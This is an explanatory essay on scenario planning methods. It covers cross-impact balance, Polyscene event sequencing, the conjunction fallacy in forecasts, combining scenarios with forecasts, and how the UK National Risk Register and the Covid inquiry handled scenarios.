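With more drivers, the method can also reveal connections that nobody entered in the matrix. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances each agree with a statement, disagree with it or are indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree, while Ray, who takes the opposite side to Max, disagrees along with Helen and Tom. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both combinations, although neither listens to the other, because Tom follows Helen and Helen follows Ray.

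### How far to trust the result

The result is only as reliable as the team's judgements. Suppose manufacturers have full order books for years, so the operator cannot get more transformers or crews however much it wants them. The team then sets all influences on capacity to zero, so ample and thin capacity tie at zero in every combination. Four combinations pass the check, two with tense relations and frequent attacks and two with calm relations and rare attacks. These now include the worst case and Quiet Border.

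A single judgement can matter just as much. In the original matrix, ample capacity scores +1 for rare attacks. If the team raises this to +3 because it believes attackers give up when they see quick repairs, frequent attacks score −1 in the tense, ample, frequent combination, which then fails. Only calm, thin, rare is left, so the operator would be told that peace is the only coherent future on the basis of one opinion about what discourages a foreign intelligence service.

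Cross-impact balance looks for combinations that sustain themselves, but the operator may also have to live through a temporary one. A new transformer takes two years to arrive, and in that time the operator could face tense relations, thin capacity and frequent attacks together. The board should therefore ask why the worst case failed the check before dropping it. It failed because the analysis assumed the operator would build capacity in response to attacks. If that takes two years, the operator's ability to respond in time is a load-bearing assumption of its plan.

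To see where an inconsistent combination leads, analysts can change each failing driver to its highest-scoring value, test again, and repeat. A single change, from thin to ample capacity, turns the worst case into Running Repairs. In Weimer-Jehle's example of the five acquaintances, one starting combination takes five rounds to settle.

Some combinations lead to one another in a cycle, so none of them is consistent. If the operator's team removes relations from the matrix and keeps only capacity and attacks, all four remaining combinations fail the consistency check. Frequent attacks lead the operator to build capacity, ample capacity discourages the attackers, the quiet years lead to cuts, and low capacity invites new attacks. This cycle is a believable history, but a team that kept only consistent combinations would discard it.

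*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) cites a related criticism by Salo and colleagues that consistency rules can leave very few scenarios or none. The rules can also leave too many to read. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues list a study of Germany's energy transition that produced 1,725 storylines for statistical analysis. The researchers worked out four of them in detail.

The method also assumes that influences simply add together, so the operator's team cannot directly record that thin capacity tempts the attackers only when relations are already tense. The team would need to add another driver that combines the two conditions.

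Teams can take their judgements from published research, experts or stakeholders. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses AI-simulated experts instead of a workshop. This makes it easier to fill in a large matrix, such as one with ten drivers and three values each, which needs 810 judgements. But the calculation treats a guess the same way as a judgement based on years of research, so the team still has to ask for the reason behind each score.

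Ross suggests treating the matrix as uncertain. Analysts draw many matrices from a range of possible scores for each influence and record where each run ends. The operator could let the influence of ample capacity on rare attacks vary from 0 to +3 and see how often Running Repairs survives. If it survived in 70 per cent of the runs, that would show how much the result depends on the disputed score, but it would not mean a 70 per cent chance of frequent attacks.

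Ross separates these runs from those with a single shock or a different set of influences throughout, so that analysts can see why the outcomes differ. At each step the program can also measure how far the drivers are from a consistent combination, so the operator would know how unstable its worst case is. Ross cautions that such runs project expert judgement forward in time and that nobody should treat them as a model validated against data.

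### Re-examining the climate panel's scenarios

Cross-impact balance has mostly been used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page by ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where the method was developed. The method has also been used to check a scenario set that scientists and governments already relied on.

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. Six modelling teams produced them from four storylines about how the world might develop. The scenarios fell into six groups. Three of the groups belonged to one storyline, A1, and differed in whether the world relied on fossil fuels, mainly on other energy sources (A1T), or on a balance of the two. The IPCC described all 40 scenarios as equally valid and gave none a probability.

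The models calculated emissions in detail, but the storylines behind them came from a much looser process. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote researchers who complained in 2008 that the social and political side of such scenarios was as hard to analyse as the physical side, and that methods for writing storylines had not kept up.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested the IPCC's storylines with cross-impact balance. They treated each storyline as a combination of assumptions about separate drivers and scored how well those assumptions supported one another. They could then rank the storylines alongside a very large number of combinations the IPCC had not chosen.

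Schweizer and Kriegler found that the IPCC's four storylines varied widely in internal consistency. They also found that the set underrepresented futures in which the world develops by burning a great deal of carbon. A reviewer who read only the published scenarios could have identified the inconsistent ones but would probably not have noticed that this type of future was underrepresented.

In Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, the carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions possibly higher than any the IPCC discussed, stay perfectly consistent when she changes the judgements. The consistency of the A1T scenarios, which have the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, depends much more on one group of judgements. These scenarios become substantially more consistent if global environmental policy promotes clean and efficient energy more strongly. Schweizer recommends including energy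 and emissions policy as explicit drivers so that readers can see how much the scenarios depend on them.

Schweizer concludes that some of the IPCC's scenarios are less plausible than others as descriptions of long-term trends, because they describe unstable or transitional states. A world that is giving up fossil fuels is in transition by definition, so a method that favours self-sustaining combinations will tend to give it a low score, as it does the operator's worst case. The low score is a good reason to ask what would keep the transition going, but it does not show that the transition cannot happen.

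She also notes that global emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. That fits her finding about the gap, although a few years of data are weak evidence about scenarios that run to 2100. Whether a more consistent scenario is also more likely is a separate question.

### Checking the order of events and the actors' reasons

Cross-impact balance gives the operator a combination such as tense, ample, frequent, but it does not explain how the operator gets there. Abdelwahed and colleagues built their program Polyscene, published in October 2026, to check whole sequences of events. An analyst gives the program four things:

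- the situation at the start
- the events that can occur, with what each one requires and what it changes
- rules that must hold throughout the story
- what each actor wants

The analyst also limits the number of events. The program then searches all permitted sequences and returns one scenario for each different combination of driver values that a sequence can end in.

The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. At the start, the oil cartel is united and the region is at peace. Five events can occur: a war breaks out, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, the cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the importer's economy grows. The importer can resupply its ally only after war has broken out, the cartel can impose an embargo only after the resupply, and the economy can grow only after the cartel has split.

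With a limit of three events, these requirements allow fourteen sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Polyscene requires every event to have consequences, so it rejects the ten in which a war or a split has none. Two more leave the importer's economic strength unchanged, which makes them irrelevant to Shell, whose concern in this example is the importer's ability to buy oil. In one of the remaining two scenarios, war breaks out, the importer resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

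Polyscene checks every situation in the story against the rule that an embargo needs a united cartel, not only the situation in which the embargo begins. It therefore rejects a sequence of war, resupply, embargo and cartel split, even though each event was possible when it occurred.

In Polyscene, an actor has a reason to act if the action brings about something the actor wants, responds to something done to the actor, or starts a chain of events that leads to one of these. The importer wants its ally resupplied and the cartel wants the embargo, so the program accepts both actions. If the analyst had forgotten to record what the cartel wants, the program would have rejected the embargo, and therefore the scenario most like what happened in 1973.

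This is a serious risk in security work, where the defender often knows least about the adversary's aims. If the operator's analysts assume that the neighbour only wants to cause blackouts, the program could reject a scenario in which the neighbour's agents damage a transformer just to see how long the repair takes. The condition about answering, by contrast, is easy to meet. Any action that one country directs at another counts as an answer if the second has already directed an action at the first, however badly the two actions match.

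### Testing the program on wars and shipping

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried Polyscene on conflicts among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They wrote 65 types of event, from public statements to armed attacks, and used news data to describe relations between the countries on 1 January 2021. The six countries form fifteen pairs, each either at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 possible combinations. With a limit of five events, the program could reach eight of these combinations and returned one scenario for each.

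Five pairs go to war in at least one of the eight scenarios. By 1 January 2026, three of those pairs had fought, and no other pair had. The table compares the starting situation with what the program produced and what happened.

| Pair | Relations on 1 January 2021 | At war in a scenario | Fought by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran and United States | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
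| Iran and Ukraine | Hostile | Yes | No |
| Russia and Ukraine | Tense | Yes | Yes |
| Russia and United States | Tense | Yes | No |
| Russia and Israel | Tense | No | No |
| China and United States | Tense | No | No |
| The other eight pairs | Neutral | No | No |

The news data already marked seven of the fifteen pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven. Picking five of the seven at random would include all three wars in two attempts out of seven, compared with about one in 45 when picking five of all fifteen. The program therefore added something to the news data, but much less than the one-in-45 figure would suggest, because an analyst in 2021 would not have picked at random from all fifteen.

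Some scenarios also ended in wars that did happen, but through an odd series of events. In the only one that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Russia makes demands, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, Ukraine threatens Russia, and Russia then masses its forces and attacks. Russia did mass its forces before invading in February 2022, but the appeal to Iran is strange because Iran is hostile to Ukraine in the program's starting data. In the scenario where only Iran and the United States go to war, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar.

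Abdelwahed and colleagues compared only which pairs were at war, so these differences did not count against the program. But they could matter a great deal to a planner. A Ukrainian official preparing for the first scenario would watch for the effects of a Ukrainian threat, and an American commander preparing for the second would expect to be attacked without having struck first.

The second test concerned a European manufacturer whose parts come from Asia through the Suez Canal. Starting again from 1 January 2021 with a limit of five events, the program returned three scenarios. In one, the canal is closed and container ships take another route. In another, the ships have changed route but the canal has reopened. In the third, the canal is closed and the ships have not changed route.

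The first outcome occurred in March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given blocked the canal for six days. The researchers do not count it because they used it to set the program's threshold for a closed route. The second began in December 2023, when attacks on ships in the Red Sea drove container lines to the longer route around Africa. In the program's version, the ships change route because of a blockage, which the authorities later clear.

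In January 2024, however, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late. None of the three scenarios includes a halt. In the model, the manufacturer stops production only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which exceeds the limit on events. Raising the limit to seven does not add a new outcome. The model counts each late delivery as one event, however long the delay, so a single very late ship cannot stop the factory. A halt was probably the most important outcome to find for a manufacturer asking how a disruption would affect its supply of parts.

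The researchers ran the same kind of model for the Panama Canal. The program correctly found that ships would be diverted, but the cause in its scenario was a blockage, when the real cause was drought. The scenario also sent the ships around South America, whereas the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by rail. The analysts had not included a railway in the model, so no scenario could use one.

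### Can a model written afterwards show foresight?

Abdelwahed and colleagues took some precautions against hindsight. They used news and economic data from before the starting date and set the conflict test's thresholds using weeks in 2020. They took the event types from older sources, including a standard 2002 classification of political events. They present the comparison with later events as a retrospective reading rather than an independent test.

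But the researchers built the model in 2026, and using dated sources does not remove everything they knew by then. Five of the six countries in the conflict test went on to fight in one of the three wars. An analyst choosing countries in January 2021 would not have known this and might have included India and Pakistan, or left out Ukraine. The researchers also had to decide what each event requires, how quickly a threat can turn into an attack, and how many events to allow. They justify the limit of five events as the smallest number that lets two wars appear in one scenario. Hindsight could still have influenced each of these choices unintentionally.

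The researchers also used a looser definition of war for the later events than for the program's starting data. The starting data would record a war only if each side used force against the other at least 280 times in a week, as counted from news reports. For the later events, they counted any case in which both sides struck the other's forces or territory. They explain that nobody can count a week's news reports five years in advance. But only the looser definition allows the short exchanges between Iran and the United States in June 2025 to count as a success.

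The tests therefore show that Polyscene can turn a description of 2021 into sequences that end in some of the outcomes that followed, but not that a team using it in 2021 would have foreseen those outcomes. To find that out, the researchers could publish a model and its scenarios now, along with definitions of what will count as a war or a closed route, and leave them all unchanged until 2031. They should also ask a few analysts to name the likely wars from the same news data, because the program has to do better than a list of countries that are already hostile to each other.

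## Is a coherent scenario more likely to come true?

A coherent scenario is more likely than one that contradicts itself, which cannot happen. But writers also make a scenario more convincing by adding details that fit, and each new detail almost always lowers the chance that the whole scenario comes true, and never raises it.

### How detail lowers the odds

The story of Empty Yard has five main steps, from the expulsion of diplomats to the attack on two cities. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A ten-step story with the same odds at each step has about an 11 per cent chance, even though each step looks likely.

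For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

People easily confuse this rule with the fact that a cause makes its effect more likely. Suppose the neighbour's trade talks with the operator's government have a 30 per cent chance of failing, and the chance of an attack is 40 per cent if they fail and 10 per cent if they succeed. There is then a 12 per cent chance that the talks fail and the neighbour attacks, and a 7 per cent chance that they succeed and it attacks anyway, so the total chance of an attack is 19 per cent. If the talks do fail, the operator should raise its estimate from 19 to 40 per cent. Until then, "the talks fail and the neighbour attacks", at 12 per cent, is less likely than "the neighbour attacks", at 19 per cent.

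A consistency check does not measure how likely a scenario is to come true. The carbon-intensive futures in Schweizer's climate study passed theirs easily, which suggests only that such a world would tend to persist once it existed.

The board needs to know the chance of losing more transformers than it has spares for any reason, not only through the events in Empty Yard. Fires, storms or a faulty batch could also cause such a loss. If ten unrelated causes each have a 5 per cent chance over five years, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 per cent. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warn that people who judge probability by telling stories tend to overlook this combined chance. They judge an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps to be more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

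### Asking forecasters about Poland

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

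Every future in which both events happen includes a suspension, so the longer version cannot be more likely than the shorter one. Yet the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. The table reports this result and two others as geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating the average.

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension: 0.47% |
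| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000: 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the pattern to how people think about causes. People find it easier to judge how likely a break in relations would be after an invasion than how likely both events are together. Because the break seems quite likely after an invasion, people raise their estimate for the pair, even though the invasion itself is improbable. Tversky and Kahneman suspect the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

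Adding a motive also makes a scenario seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman asked 171 students to rank, by likelihood, what the police might conclude about a secretive businessman under investigation. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the option was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did.

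A coherent scenario needs actors with reasons for what they do, but adding those reasons makes the scenario less probable. If the group working on Empty Yard explains why the neighbour's agents wait for the third winter, the story becomes more coherent and seems more likely, even though its probability falls.

### Did the forecasters make a mistake?

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many people who seem to break the conjunction rule understand "probability" in a different sense. They tested this on Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

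Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who did not speak German well. The students offered 39 paraphrases, but only seven were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Of the 15 who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. A student may also reasonably assume that the experimenters described Linda's character because they wanted it taken into account.

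This objection is strong for Linda but weaker for the Istanbul forecasters, who worked with forecasts for a living and answered on a scale from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when they left the word out. They asked students to choose a sequence of colours and offered them $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65 per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so a bet on it can never win when a bet on the shorter one loses.

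The different meanings of "probable" are a problem for planners even when no one breaks a rule of probability. If a minister asks how probable an attack is and the adviser answers with how believable the scenario sounds, the minister may spend money on the most believable scenario instead of the most likely one.

The other objection is that each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so the mention of Poland may have led one group to consider something the other had not. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981. A forecaster who thought of an invasion might reasonably have given a break in relations a higher chance than one who didn't. In that case no forecaster contradicted themselves, and the mistake may have been that the 0.14 per cent estimate was too low.

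Tversky and Kahneman partly accept this, because they describe the Californian earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen. But the two groups' estimates cannot both be right, and an official who reads a single briefing is in the same position as one of those forecasters. The error also occurs when the same person answers both questions. In one test, 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question, although every man counted in the second is also counted in the first.

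New information therefore cannot explain every such error, but it may explain some of the gap in Istanbul. This possibility gives scenario planners some support, because a story that names an overlooked cause can correct an estimate that was too low. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

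Their health survey also suggests how to ask better questions. When students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell from 65 to 31 per cent. When they were instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, it fell to 25 per cent, and with both changes it was 11 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it removes the ambiguity of "probability". Under either explanation, the operator could ask its experts to imagine 100 countries in its position and say in how many the neighbour attacks, and then in how many the talks fail and the neighbour attacks.

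### When the futures add up to 158 per cent

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters each judged one short scenario, but planners usually compare several long ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied such comparisons in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had political experts work through possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy.

According to a review by Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but the average expert's total afterwards was 158 per cent. The experts had split the general idea of a break-up into specific stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each story was vivid enough to seem fairly likely, and the experts found it hard to keep the alternatives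 in mind while judging it.

According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for specialists than for people from other fields, and larger for stories of change than for stories in which things stayed the same. It was also larger for "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and question their own views, than for "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory. This was surprising because foxes usually forecast better. When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative weights they had given the stories during the exercise.

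It is less certain that the exercise made the experts' forecasts worse. Econlib reports that they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, but LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. The exercise covered only two subjects, so one different outcome could have reversed the result. Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point in 1995, so a high estimate for its secession was not absurd.

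If a team's probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, it can scale them down. For example, if the operator's planners give their four scenarios 50, 45, 35 and 28 per cent, the total is 158, and dividing each figure by 1.58 gives about 32, 28, 22 and 18 per cent. Scaling does not change the order, however, so a scenario that the planners ranked first because they had spent longest on its story stays first.

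Scenario probabilities that total more than 100 per cent are a mistake only if the scenarios cannot happen together. Scenarios need not exclude one another or cover every possibility (Treasurers Roundtable, 2021). The operator's four combinations of relations and repair capacity do exclude one another, so their probabilities should total no more than 100 per cent. The detailed stories written about those combinations cover only a small part of what could happen, so their probabilities should add up to far less. A team that wants probabilities should therefore assign them to the combinations.

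In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock calls probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent a warning sign of incoherence, but he recommends imagining how past events might have turned out differently, which reminds people how uncertain they once were. LeCompte reports that some exercises of this kind partly corrected experts' memories of their old forecasts. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to far more than 100 per cent.

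### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Some planners avoid the problem by refusing to assign probabilities. According to Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, these planners believe there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility. Forecasters reply that they can estimate how likely those futures are.

Those who refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios also worry about how managers will use them. If the operator's planners give Quiet Border 50 per cent and Empty Yard 10 per cent, the board may plan for Quiet Border and ignore the rest. It would then be relying again on a single expected future, which the scenarios were supposed to challenge.

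They also doubt that anyone can estimate such numbers well. Wack made this point about economic forecasters, and *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that even the most experienced intelligence analysts are guessing when they forecast a break from the norm. Estimates are even harder when an adversary can react to the defender's choices. If the board buys six spare transformers because it thinks an attack is likely, the neighbour may choose another target, and the estimate no longer holds.

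Supporters of assigning probabilities answer that planners who leave them out still weight the scenarios implicitly. Suppose four extra transformers cost $40 million and would prevent $400 million of damage in Empty Yard, but would be useless in the other three scenarios. On average, the purchase pays off if Empty Yard has more than a 10 per cent chance of happening. A board that turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it has some other reason, such as a lack of cash. If the board never states a probability, nobody can ask what that judgement was based on.

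Describing likelihood in words can also hide disagreement. Two board members may both call Empty Yard plausible when one means a 2 per cent chance and the other means 30. Tetlock complains in the Edge talk that political commentators use so many words like "may" and "could" that nobody can score their forecasts afterwards.

The record of long-range forecasts partly supports both sides. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts experts made in 1988 and 1997, some extending to 2022. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. How far to trust a probability therefore depends partly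 on the subject, and a planner could check how well experts have done on similar questions.

Software designers also differ on whether to use likelihoods. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe an IBM planning tool that scores possible plans using estimated likelihoods, then groups the plans into scenarios. Their own program, Polyscene, does not use likelihoods. Some governments publish likelihood ratings alongside their scenarios.

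The objections to numerical estimates are most convincing while a team is still imagining futures, since an early estimate could lead it to drop an unfamiliar future, and less convincing once the board has to divide a budget. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) describes a procedure the operator could use at that point, in which several experts first make independent estimates. These estimates could still be poor, because knowledgeable people can be poorly calibrated, meaning that events they call 80 per cent likely do not happen about 80 per cent of the time.

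### Using forecasts as signposts

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenarios with forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock consider scenarios too broad to guide a decision and single forecasts too narrow, according to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). They suggest writing a cluster of short-term questions for each scenario and asking forecasters to estimate the answers. Changes in those estimates then indicate which future is becoming more likely. Forecasting a signpost may give the operator earlier warning than waiting for it to occur.

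The answer to a good question should differ between scenarios. Suppose the operator sees an 80 per cent chance that manufacturers will quote a wait of more than two years for a transformer in the two scenarios with poor repair capacity, and a 10 per cent chance in the other two. It puts the chance that police will arrest agents near substations at 50 per cent if relations worsen and 5 per cent if they improve. The table shows how the operator's probabilities for the scenarios should change, assuming that the two signposts are unrelated within each scenario.

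| Scenario | At the start | After a long delivery quote | After arrests as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Border | 30% | 7% | 1% |
| Long Queue | 25% | 48% | 10% |
| Running Repairs | 25% | 6% | 12% |
| Empty Yard | 20% | 39% | 77% |

The long quote makes both Long Queue and Empty Yard more likely but does not help the operator tell them apart. The arrests do, because relations improve in one scenario and worsen in the other.

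The operator can also adjust its estimates before either event happens. Its figures imply a 41.5 per cent chance of a long quote. If a group of forecasters with a good record puts the chance at 60 per cent and the operator accepts this, the probability of Empty Yard rises from 20 to 26 per cent. That may justify reserving a production slot, even if it does not justify buying a transformer.

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried the approach with three scenarios for technology and security in 2025 (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020). In one, the United States and China keep a tense balance; in another, tensions ease as a global AI industry grows; in the third, globalisation breaks down and countries develop AI separately (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). CSET broke each scenario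 into short-term predictors and chose measurable quantities for them, such as the level of trade between the United States and China. About 1,000 volunteers could then forecast those quantities on CSET's website, Foretell.

CSET's *Introducing Foretell* recommends several measures for each predictor, because no single measure captures it fully. For example, a rise in trade could mean that tensions had eased, or only that prices had gone up.

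CSET compared the volunteers' forecasts with projections from past data for the first 16 such questions to be resolved. The volunteers were better at anticipating departures from the trend. But CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* acknowledges that some questions stayed open to forecasts during the period they covered, so some volunteers may have seen part of the answer. The comparison also tested only whether people could forecast the measures, not whether the measures showed which scenario was beginning. That link still depends on the judgement of the people who chose the measures.

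The operator could put only general questions to a public website, as with an outside language model. To forecast how many spares it will have left next winter, it would need a small group of forecasters it trusts with the answer.

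## How do governments use scenarios to plan for threats?

Governments use scenarios to compare risks, decide how large their armed forces should be, and work out what they must be able to do in an emergency. A government has to divide its money between preparing for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and wars, so it needs scenarios that it can compare.

### Ranking risks

The British government assesses the most serious acute risks to the country in its classified National Security Risk Assessment. It also publishes a version for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The latest, the *National Risk Register 2026*, covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

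In the UK, the department responsible for each risk works with outside experts to write a reasonable worst-case scenario. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Panels from industry, universities, charities and local bodies then challenge the draft. Officials add scenarios when another version of the risk would need different planning, so coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate entries.

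The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an entry from an earlier edition, shows where the numbers come from. The UK has roughly 67 million people, and in this scenario:

- half of them fall ill, or about 33.5 million
- 4 per cent of those who fall ill need hospital treatment, or 1.34 million
- 2.5 per cent of those who fall ill die, or about 840,000

Planners use these figures as assumptions. A hospital can check whether it has enough beds for that number of patients, and a council can check whether it has enough mortuary space for that number of deaths, before anyone knows which disease is coming. The entry also lists what responders would need, such as contact tracing that can expand quickly and stocks of protective equipment.

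Officials also look for consequences that several risks share. A storm, a cyber attack and a fault in the grid can all cut off a hospital's electricity, and a working generator helps in each case.

The pandemic entry has very little story. The emergency lasts at least nine months and may come in waves, but nobody has to decide anything. A new scenario about a cyber attack on the police is closer to what Kahn had in mind. In the wording published by the UK Parliament, malicious software spreads through national and local systems, and police forces have to withdraw from their core systems to contain it. They then lose access to intelligence, and investigations suffer. A chief constable reading this can prepare for deciding when to disconnect.

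Each scenario gets a likelihood score from 1 (below 0.2 per cent) to 5 (above 25 per cent). For accidents and natural hazards, the score covers the next five years and is based on data and modelling. For malicious risks, it covers two years because those threats change faster. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

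The register plots both kinds of risk on one chart, which can mislead readers. A cyber attack with a 10 per cent chance over two years has about a 23 per cent chance over five years if the threat stays constant. A flood with a 10 per cent chance over five years gets the same score, although it is less than half as likely as the cyber attack over that period.

Officials rate impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the results into one score from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They also record how confident they are in each score. The table shows the ratings for four digital scenarios added in 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

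| Scenario | What happens | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on data centres | Attackers steal data and disrupt services, and recovery takes days to weeks | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Attack on a water company | Malicious software leaves the company unable to see or control its systems | 5–25% | Moderate |
| Attack on the police | Forces lose access to intelligence and operational information | 5–25% | Moderate |
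| Digital outage | Communications, transport and financial systems fail together | 1% to over 25% | Moderate to catastrophic |

"Moderate" here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The range for the digital outage is so wide that it hardly helps in ranking the risk, though stating a single number with confidence would probably be worse.

The 2026 edition also has a new entry on interference in elections and other democratic processes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials removed the entry on Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less. They also raised the impact rating for a drinking water supply failure to catastrophic, after further analysis showed it would affect essential services much more than they had expected.

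### The pandemic the UK did not plan for

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They put its likelihood at 3 per cent a year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and estimated that it would kill 750,000 people in a reasonable worst case. Hallett (2024) quotes this briefing in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 public inquiry, which she chairs.

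The 3 per cent in the briefing is the chance of a pandemic of any severity, while the 750,000 deaths would result from an extreme one, which must be less likely. The worst pandemic of the twentieth century, in 1918–20, killed about 228,000 people in the UK, although the population was smaller then.

A more serious problem was that the only two scenarios for human infectious disease in the risk assessments were a flu pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease that never reached the scale of a pandemic.

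| Assessment | Flu pandemic: deaths | Flu pandemic: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The health department based the new-disease scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–03. The department's expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. Hallett calls using SARS as the only model a significant error, because it led planners to assume that a disease other than flu would not spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

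Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023. The government had considered a death toll this high, because its worst case for flu was well above it, but it had not planned how to stop such a disease from spreading. In the flu scenario, half the population falls ill and no countermeasure slows the virus. In the 2019 scenario for a new disease, which has far fewer deaths than Covid-19 caused, health workers trace patients' contacts and bring the outbreak under control after about 2,000 cases. Neither scenario gave anyone a reason to plan contact tracing for an epidemic of hundreds of thousands of cases.

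Hancock told the inquiry that assuming that nothing could reduce the spread was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, accepted that officials had not thought enough about stopping a pandemic, but he also thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

The scenario left out the government's response, so it also left out the harm that response could do. In April 2022 a government board noted that the assessments still contained no full analysis of measures such as lockdown, which had partly caused a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020. Hallett also found that officials had paid too little attention to how poverty and long-term ill health would make some people more vulnerable.

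Hallett's last criticism is that the risk assessments had too little connection to actual plans. Between 2008 and 2019, they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked for it, it received only two interim plans, written by public health agencies for SARS and the related disease MERS. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed. Another scenario might therefore have changed little by itself, because someone would still have had to build the testing laboratories and hire the contact tracers.

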